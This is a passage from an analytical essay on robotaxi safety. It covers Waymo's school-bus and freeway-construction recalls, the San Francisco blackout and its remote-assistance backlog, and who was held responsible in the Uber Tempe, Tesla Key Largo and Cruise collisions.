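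The earliest doubts came from Austin, where the school district said that five of its incidents happened in November 2025, after Waymo had issued a software update (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Waymo was updating its fleet in stages, so some of those five cars may not have had the new version yet, but the staged rollout cannot explain the January incidents.

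Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, also reports the claim as being about school bus tickets. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, because the 19 Austin violations came in roughly the first three months of a school year, on a bus fleet with cameras, and by early November 2026 Waymo had been through most of the same months again. But the period since March includes a long summer holiday, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation and deciding to act on it. In December 2025, Atlanta's courts could not process ordinary traffic citations for driverless cars.

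NHTSA's statement and Waymo's can both be true. If most of the later incidents happened between November and March, the recall fix was inadequate and something Waymo did afterwards worked better. That would be good news about the cars in late 2026, but it would also mean Waymo was wrong in December 2025, when it told the public the problem was solved and refused the district's request on that basis.

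The request was modest. Koopman adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars during school hours, or routed its cars around buses using the apps that show parents where a bus is. Waymo had not shown that its cars passed school buses less often than human drivers do. Without that evidence, its best argument is not persuasive, namely that people would have taken other cars instead and that other cars pass school buses too.

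### Tickets for people and updates for fleets

Koopman thinks Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses more often than human drivers do, perhaps ten times as often, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses all along. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many they passed, and the same figures for human drivers. NHTSA's December letter asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered.

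He also reports that only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend. Comparing that with one robotaxi company's 19 violations in one autumn is not quite a fair test of whether people learn much faster, because most drivers seldom meet a stopped school bus. Many would never get a second ticket even if the first had taught them nothing.

It also depends on who counts as the driver. There may have been few repeat offenders in Austin if every Waymo is a separate driver, but if the software is the driver, the same driver committed 19 violations. The second view makes more sense, because the software makes the mistake and is what an engineer has to correct. Koopman takes this view when he writes that a human with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a points system that would take automated drivers off the road after repeated offences.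 But the software drives far more than any person. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet drove as many miles in a week as 150 average American drivers do in a year, at around 13,500 miles each. A points system would have to allow for mileage, or every large fleet would lose its licence.

Waymo's correction reached its whole fleet in 12 days, whereas a driver who gets a ticket learns only for themselves. But the August release had spread the same way, and by Waymo's account it made the cars worse at something they had been doing properly. A person who has learned to stop for school buses does not usually forget because they have become better at predicting other traffic. Software can lose an ability like this with any release, so the previous version's safe miles are weaker evidence about the new version than they appear.

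A reader who replied to Koopman's article argued for judging the cars by net risk and added that almost everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day. The reader also agreed that Waymo needed to fix the problem and supported the investigation. A car can stop for school buses and still avoid crashes, and Waymo assumed in its own remedy that its cars could do both.

### Closed freeway lanes

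A similar pattern occurred with closed roads in 2026, when a fault recurred after a recall. Waymo describes the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge.

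Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, and that these two faults could act together. In the second fault, as with the school buses, the software put a sensible aim ahead of a prohibition. The company restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began sending out new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition, changed the software's priorities and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

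They lasted less than five months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November alone. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police slow traffic by driving in front of it. The car went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too.

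California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's driverless car permits, then banned Waymo from state freeways. Its spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with construction workers in them. Kelety (2026) reported the decision on 17 November in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo soon stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

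The cars had not hit anything or hurt anyone in the closed lanes. The department's stated reason was that the cars kept driving where workers were present. This seems reasonable, because workers in a closed lane rely on the closure to keep traffic out, and they have very little time to get out of the way if a car's software fails to detect them at freeway speed. A regulator that looked only at net risk would instead have asked how often human drivers enter closed lanes, and whether passengers would be any safer making the same trips with a human driver. Waymo's published crash comparison could not have reassured the department, because it leaves out freeways.

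The Austin school district had asked for a pause and been refused. California's regulator could require one because it controlled a permit, and within about a week of the roadblock the cars were off the freeways. Koopman had found no visible consequence for Waymo from any state regulator over the school buses.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The first concerned cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo had not finished a permanent remedy, so the interim one was to keep its cars off freeways. The second concerned police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed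 Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished updating its cars for that fault on 6 November.

### Why cones and gestures are harder than signs

An ordinary stop sign is easy for a self-driving car to handle because it stays in the same place for years, has a standard shape, and means the same thing to every driver at every hour. A company can record the sign on a map, and the car can then check its camera data against the map.

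The sign on a school bus looks almost the same as an ordinary stop sign but appears without warning. A driver at an ordinary stop sign stops and then goes when the way is clear, whereas a driver at a school bus has to stay stopped. Koopman suggests that a system which learns to drive mainly from examples may struggle with such differences, because the school bus sign is much rarer in the examples than the ordinary one. A car that stops for a bus and then drives on is doing what an ordinary stop sign requires. Waymo gave another cause for its school bus fault, but the difficulty Koopman describes is a general one.

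A single traffic cone is just an object to avoid, but a row of cones closes a lane, even though the gaps between them may be wide enough to drive through, as the seven cars in the Bay Area did. The software has to infer an unpainted line from the cones. The closed lane may also be the emptiest on the road, so a system that tries to keep away from other vehicles may favor it. If a road agency has planned the closure, a company can find out beforehand and send its cars another way, and Waymo's June remedy included better information of this kind. This information doesn't help when a crew moves its cones, or when police close a lane because of a crash five minutes earlier.

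Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* describes how Californian police run a rolling roadblock, which has no cones or fixed location. One or more patrol cars enter the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where a crew can clear debris or deal with an accident. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California and was confused the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind because the officer probably didn't want to be overtaken.

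Hogan did not need a rule for rolling roadblocks because guessing what the officer wanted was enough. A robotaxi that cannot make such a guess needs something safe to do when it is in doubt. On a city street it can usually stop, but stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous, so there the car has to keep making decisions about a situation it has failed to recognise.

An officer's hand signals override the traffic lights, so a car that obeys them must sometimes go through a red light, which it must otherwise never do. The software therefore has to tell an officer from a bystander waving at a friend. It also has to keep following an instruction when its view of the officer is blocked, as a human driver would if a truck passed between them just after the officer held up a hand. The collision behind the November recall suggests that Waymo's software did not reliably do this, though the company's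 public description is too brief to confirm it.

Hogan expects companies to solve these problems "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience. Waymo's record with school buses gives this some support, since its cars have had no school bus citations for months if the company's statement is right. Its record on construction zones is less encouraging. NHTSA had already looked at them in an investigation of Waymo from May 2024 to July 2025, which also covered collisions with gates and chains and NHTSA's wider concern about how the cars responded to traffic control devices. Waymo recalled its cars over construction zones in June 2026 and again in November.

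The faults also occur in clusters. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did in the Bay Area on another. These look like common-cause failures, since the cars shared a driving system. Until engineers find a lasting fix, the dependable remedy is to shrink the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways.

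## Fire scenes and the San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi usually stops when its software cannot interpret the scene. Considered alone, this is sensible, because a stationary car seldom injures anyone. But a car that stops in front of a fire engine or ambulance puts the people waiting for help at greater risk.

By August 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Without a matching count for human drivers, we can't tell from these totals whether robotaxis got in the way more often per mile. But they are harder to move. A firefighter can wave or shout at a human driver. With a robotaxi, the crew tries hand signals and then tries to reach the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company can't move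 the car either, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can move it. This description comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

In August 2023 a long line of Cruise cars also got stuck in San Francisco's North Beach district. The reported cause was a mobile phone network overloaded by a concert elsewhere. This was a common-cause failure, since one overloaded network stranded every car in the line. Koopman and Widen asked in 2024 what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic signals. They also suggested that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another one is already stuck, which would have kept the line short.

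Driverless cars kept blocking emergency crews after Cruise's had left the roads. On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people outside a bar in Austin. A bystander filmed a Waymo blocking an ambulance and other responders, according to Officer.com's *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* reports that a police officer had to leave the emergency response to move the car, and that first responders have had to intervene in at least six similar cases.

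### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The power cut in San Francisco began at 1:09 p.m. on a Saturday, after a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), it peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of those PG&E serves in the city. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo designs its cars to do the same, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car also requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

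Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said they had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities had power cuts too. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. It resumed most of the service the next day.

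The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, an average of about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED and SFCTA both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops rather than cars. Waymo adds that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, such as when a car was waiting behind another stationary vehicle.

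In the city's records, SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Seven involved Waymos blocking public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

Three incidents directly affected the fire department. At 2:20 p.m. the first firefighters to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo so that other units could get in. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. a crew left for a fire in Chinatown, and the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another. A dispatcher who asked Waymo to remove a car from Grant Avenue was still on hold at 5:53 p.m.

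By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted one of Waymo's chief executives, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue. His messages appear in *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted by Mass Transit. Over three hours he sent five texts with the locations of stalled cars, and at first got a thumbs-up emoji in reply. Emergency dispatchers meanwhile made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The city's 911 line received about 40% more calls than usual that day.

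The extent of the harm is uncertain. The city admits that it cannot easily separate the effects of stalled robotaxis from those of the blackout, and its staff had more urgent work than filing reports about Waymo. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city has records of at least four such incidents. But the 40-minute delay to an ambulance is a serious harm, whatever happened to the patient.

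### Management and software

In AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), Koopman said the problem looked to him like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said more bluntly that "California loses power all the time" in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

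Waymo's explanation largely supports Koopman. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is adapting them to its now larger fleet.

The timing also supports him. Waymo suspended service three and a half hours after firefighters moved the car at the substation, and dispatchers had been calling the hotline since about three o'clock. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told city supervisors in March that the company had not paused immediately because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is a good reason not to cancel trips under way, but Waymo could have finished those and stopped taking new bookings. PG&E's overly optimistic forecasts of when the power would return were a better excuse for the delay.

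Waymo's caution is defensible, because a driver who misreads a dark junction may hit somebody, while waiting a few seconds for a second opinion does little harm. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance but thought the cars would not have caused the jams if they had been allowed to cross without the check. His remedy is compatible with Koopman's, since a company can reduce the number of requests and still stop service when too many arrive.

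### How a backlog grows

A simple queue shows how a fleet can go from coping to stalling. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 800 cars are driving through a blackout and together reach 400 dark signals a minute. At 5% of these crossings the car asks for help, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. The average number of busy agents is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes:

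20 requests × 0.5 minutes = 10 agents

If requests came independently of one another, a company with 20 agents would need more than 20 at once less than 1% of the time.

Now suppose that evening falls, traffic backs up, and cars request help at 30% of crossings. That makes 120 requests a minute, which would take 60 agents to handle. The 20 agents on duty can answer only 40 a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 80 a minute.

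The queue cannot grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car does not reach any more signals. Half the fleet is stationary within ten minutes. Each moving car sends an average of 0.15 requests a minute, so requests arrive only as fast as they are cleared once about 267 cars are still moving and 533 are standing at junctions. The queue then levels off, and each request takes about 13 minutes to clear. Even this is optimistic, because in the model the remaining cars drive freely. On real streets they would get stuck behind the stationary ones, along with all other traffic, and soon the whole fleet would stall.

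With 20 agents, the tipping point comes when cars request help at 10% of crossings. Below that rate, waits are short and a manager watching the average response time sees little sign of a problem. Above it, cars begin to pile up, even though each one is behaving as it did an hour earlier. Suspending service may not clear the streets at once, because cars returning to a depot still have to cross dark signals. This may be one reason the city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides.

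### The people who answer

The most detailed public information about remote assistants comes from questions Senator Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to say how often their staff help the cars. Without that number, nobody outside a company can do the calculation above with real figures.

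The companies were more open about what happens when nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, monitors its assistants' workload and can put fewer cars on the road when it gets too high. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

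Waymo has roughly 70 assistants on duty at any time, about half in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's letter to Markey says that they answer within seconds on average, and that the car resolves most of its questions before an assistant replies. If one centre fails, for example because of a fire alarm in Michigan, another takes over its work. This doesn't protect against a surge of requests from San Francisco, because every centre draws on the same pool of assistants. Waymo plans its staffing from projected trips and mileage by city and time of day, which works when demand is normal.

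Waymo's published figures do not fully explain the backlog. Seven thousand dark signals in eleven hours average about 11 a minute, far fewer than the 400 in the invented example. Even if the cars had crossed them all within one hour, asked for help every time and waited 30 seconds for each answer, 58 agents could have kept up. Perhaps answers took much longer than usual that evening, or the cars sent many requests about other problems, such as the traffic around them. There may also have been few agents available. The 70 agents also cover Waymo's other cities, the figure dates from February rather than December, and Waymo passes each request only to someone certified for that type of question. The company treats its staffing ratios as confidential.

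Much of the political argument has been about Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. Markey's office criticises Waymo for using them because they do not need an American driving licence and their connection is slower. Waymo's letter gives a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds from abroad, against 150 from its American centres. The extra tenth of a second makes no difference to a car that has been waiting for several minutes, so Waymo's claim that location did not matter in the blackout is believable. The criticism about licences is fairer, since local traffic law determines what a dark signal means, though Waymo says it trains all its agents in American road rules. Assistants based in America can also make mistakes, as one in Michigan did by wrongly clearing a car to pass a school bus in Austin.

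What a car does while it waits matters more. In the first days after the blackout, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. When that happens, Waymo's cars are supposed to find a suitable place and pull over. Waymo said instead that its human agents were overloaded, and told the regulator that cars unsure about a junction wait until an agent deals with the request. So the cars apparently had a fallback for a broken connection but none for a slow answer, a flaw in the software that Koopman's diagnosis somewhat understates.

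For four years, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pressed SAE, the body that defines the levels of automation, to set a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", or safe state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car waiting for remote assistance fits Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a state. With a proper minimum standard, a company could not count a halt in the middle of a junction as a safe state.

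### Halting a fleet early

Waymo's fix lets it mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context so they need to ask for help less often. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert, so the company can react sooner. In the invented example, cutting the share of crossings that need help from 30% back to 5% would clear the backlog in about 20 minutes with the same 20 agents. However, the cars now make more of these decisions alone. Whether that makes them less safe depends on how often the assistants were correcting mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

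Stock exchanges faced a similar problem after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. As prices fell, many automated traders sold or withdrew from the market. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but when many did it together, almost no buyers were left. An automatic five-second pause in a major futures market gave buyers time to return. Exchanges already halted trading when the whole market fell very sharply, and after the crash they added automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast.

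The lesson for robotaxis is that the trigger for a halt should be set in advance, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis whether conditions are bad enough. Unlike halted shares, stopped cars can block streets, so a fleet needs somewhere to park and has to start parking while the roads are still clear enough to get there. An early halt is therefore more important for cars than for shares, which supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have acted at the first signs of trouble. Waymo's new alert could serve as such a trigger, but the company has not said how many requests set it off or whether it stops the service automatically.

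SFMTA asked the state to require more than an internal alert. It wants companies to write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. It also pointed to an earlier incident on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. In response to the commission's questions, Waymo said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current proceeding.

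Waymo was more apologetic in front of the city's supervisors. Cooper admitted that "we did not perform well" in communicating during the outage, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. He said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say by how much. He also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software, though new state rules let emergency officials order fleets out of an area. The city's request is reasonable, because two such messages went out in the first five minutes of the Chinatown fire, and six minutes later a dispatcher was asking Waymo to clear Grant Avenue.

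The blackout fix also covers only one cause of stalled cars. It tells a car which signals are dark, which does not help when the battery is flat. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymos in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Days later, NHTSA sent developers its letter about blocked emergency crews and demanded a solution. *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that a city supervisor was seeking fines for such obstruction.

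## Tempe, Key Largo and Cruise: who was held responsible

If San Francisco starts fining robotaxi companies for blocking fire engines, the companies should clearly pay, because the cars have no drivers. Responsibility is harder to assign when someone gets hurt, especially if a human was supposed to be supervising the car. American institutions assigned it differently after three collisions between 2018 and 2023. In Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the human supervisor but not the company. In Key Largo, Florida, a jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla. After the San Francisco collision, California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had failed to disclose information to the state.

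### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg while the car approached her at about 44 miles per hour.

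| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
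| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a series of new objects, with no history from which to predict their paths. When a classification lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed she would travel along the lane, as a car or bicycle normally would.

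The car detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but didn't brake hard. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the car to wait for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would slow gently and sound an alert, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

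Besides imposing the wait, Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach, longer than the car had left. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, let braking build up four times as fast and allowed the car to brake to soften a collision it could not avoid.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars interfered and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

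This left Vasquez as the last safeguard, and Uber had weakened that safeguard too. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. In those they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rules on phones. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to expect jaywalkers, but its software did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

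Vasquez also behaved badly. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the collision.

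The board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

### Why prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber

In March 2019 the Yavapai County prosecutor, who had the case because the county where the crash happened had a conflict of interest, wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not explain her reasoning in detail. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

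The case against Vasquez was much easier to make than the case against Uber. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take, and state law separately bans drivers from watching video. Uber's failings came from many separate decisions, most made for respectable engineering reasons, such as preventing false alarms or radar interference. To convict a company of this kind of crime, prosecutors generally have to trace it to senior managers or to a specific legal duty the company broke. Arizona had imposed few duties on companies testing automated cars.

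The NTSB's findings about Uber could not fill this gap. The board does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they describe.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position Vasquez was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a person in a moral crumple zone similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. John Naughton's Observer column, reposted on Memex as *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to Vasquez and compares her with the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane. It quotes Elish's description of a zone that protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

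Part of the idea fits Vasquez badly, because it concerns people who are blamed unfairly for a machine they had little control over. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time to use both. People who monitor a reliable system gradually stop paying attention, an effect known as automation complacency, which gets worse as failures become rarer. But she had put her phone in the console before the car left the garage, so complacency alone does not explain her inattention.

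The idea fits Uber's side of the case much better. Uber relied on a single person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, which decades of research suggest people are bad at, and it already knew that some of its operators were using their phones. If a more conscientious operator had been on duty that night, Herzberg would probably have lived, but the same car would still have been driving in Tempe with its emergency braking held back, and sooner or later another operator would have looked away at the wrong moment. It was fair to blame Vasquez, but unfair that only she faced criminal charges.

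### Key Largo and the supervising driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to be watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

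In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. It also awarded compensation, with $23.1 million going to Angulo and $19.5 million to the estate of Benavides. The compensation covers only Tesla's third of the losses, which the jury put at about $129 million in total, because each defendant in Florida generally pays only for its own share of the fault. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

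A crash like this can lead to a negligence claim or a product liability claim. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that someone owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm as a result. A driver who takes his eyes off the road to look for a phone is a simple case. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff has to show that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm, but usually doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. The difference is smaller in practice, because courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

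Tesla argued that driver error, not a design defect, caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. It pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have expected drivers to stop watching the road, and that it could have monitored them more closely or prevented Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for.

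The law generally holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, so McGee's negligence did not automatically excuse Tesla. This kind of misuse was easy to foresee. In 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had told six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

A driver who bends down to look for a phone can kill someone in any car, so the plaintiffs' case depended on Autopilot making this behaviour more likely or more dangerous. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The jury also heard Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot. Tesla called this unfair, but Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) points out that the company had used such claims for years to sell the feature.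 The statements matter because a warning in the owner's manual is less effective if the chief executive contradicts it.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July, when several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its brief, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The concern is reasonable because juries could set different design rules in each state. But an industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution, and courts have long allowed juries to find that a common practice is not good enough.

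The punitive damages look more vulnerable. In *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a free-market group, argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to justify them. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The effect of that cap depends on which compensation the court counts. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total bill to about $170 million. Three times the whole $129 million is $387 million, so the present award would stand.

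### Cruise in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it makes sense to pull out of traffic. The car moved because it was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, but it should have stayed where it was. In the fire engine incident, a Cruise car made the opposite error and stopped when it should have moved.

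After a driverless car crashes, investigators have no driver to question, so they have to rely on the company for the video, the data and an explanation of what the software did. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what Cruise had told the authorities, and Cruise filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

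An engineer at Cruise worked out that the car had moved with the woman underneath and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. More than 100 employees knew before the company began briefing officials that morning. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and to answer questions about it if anyone asked.

| Agency | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it saw or received the full video |
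|---|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire departments | Confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath, after officials asked | Afternoon of 3 October |
| NHTSA | Nothing about the dragging | Afternoon of 3 October |
| California DMV | Nothing about the dragging | Disputed; Cruise uploaded it on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing about the dragging | 19 October |

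In their notes for the meeting with NHTSA, Cruise's staff had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". During the meeting, the video kept stalling on the engineer's home internet connection, and at one point he paused it to answer questions and never restarted it. Someone then remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Accounts differ on whether the engineer or a regulator said this first, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had done this.

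Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later, but left the dragging out of its written reports. NHTSA requires these reports to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise had assigned them to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. In the second, a week later, Cruise stated that it had nothing new to add. It included the dragging on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to.

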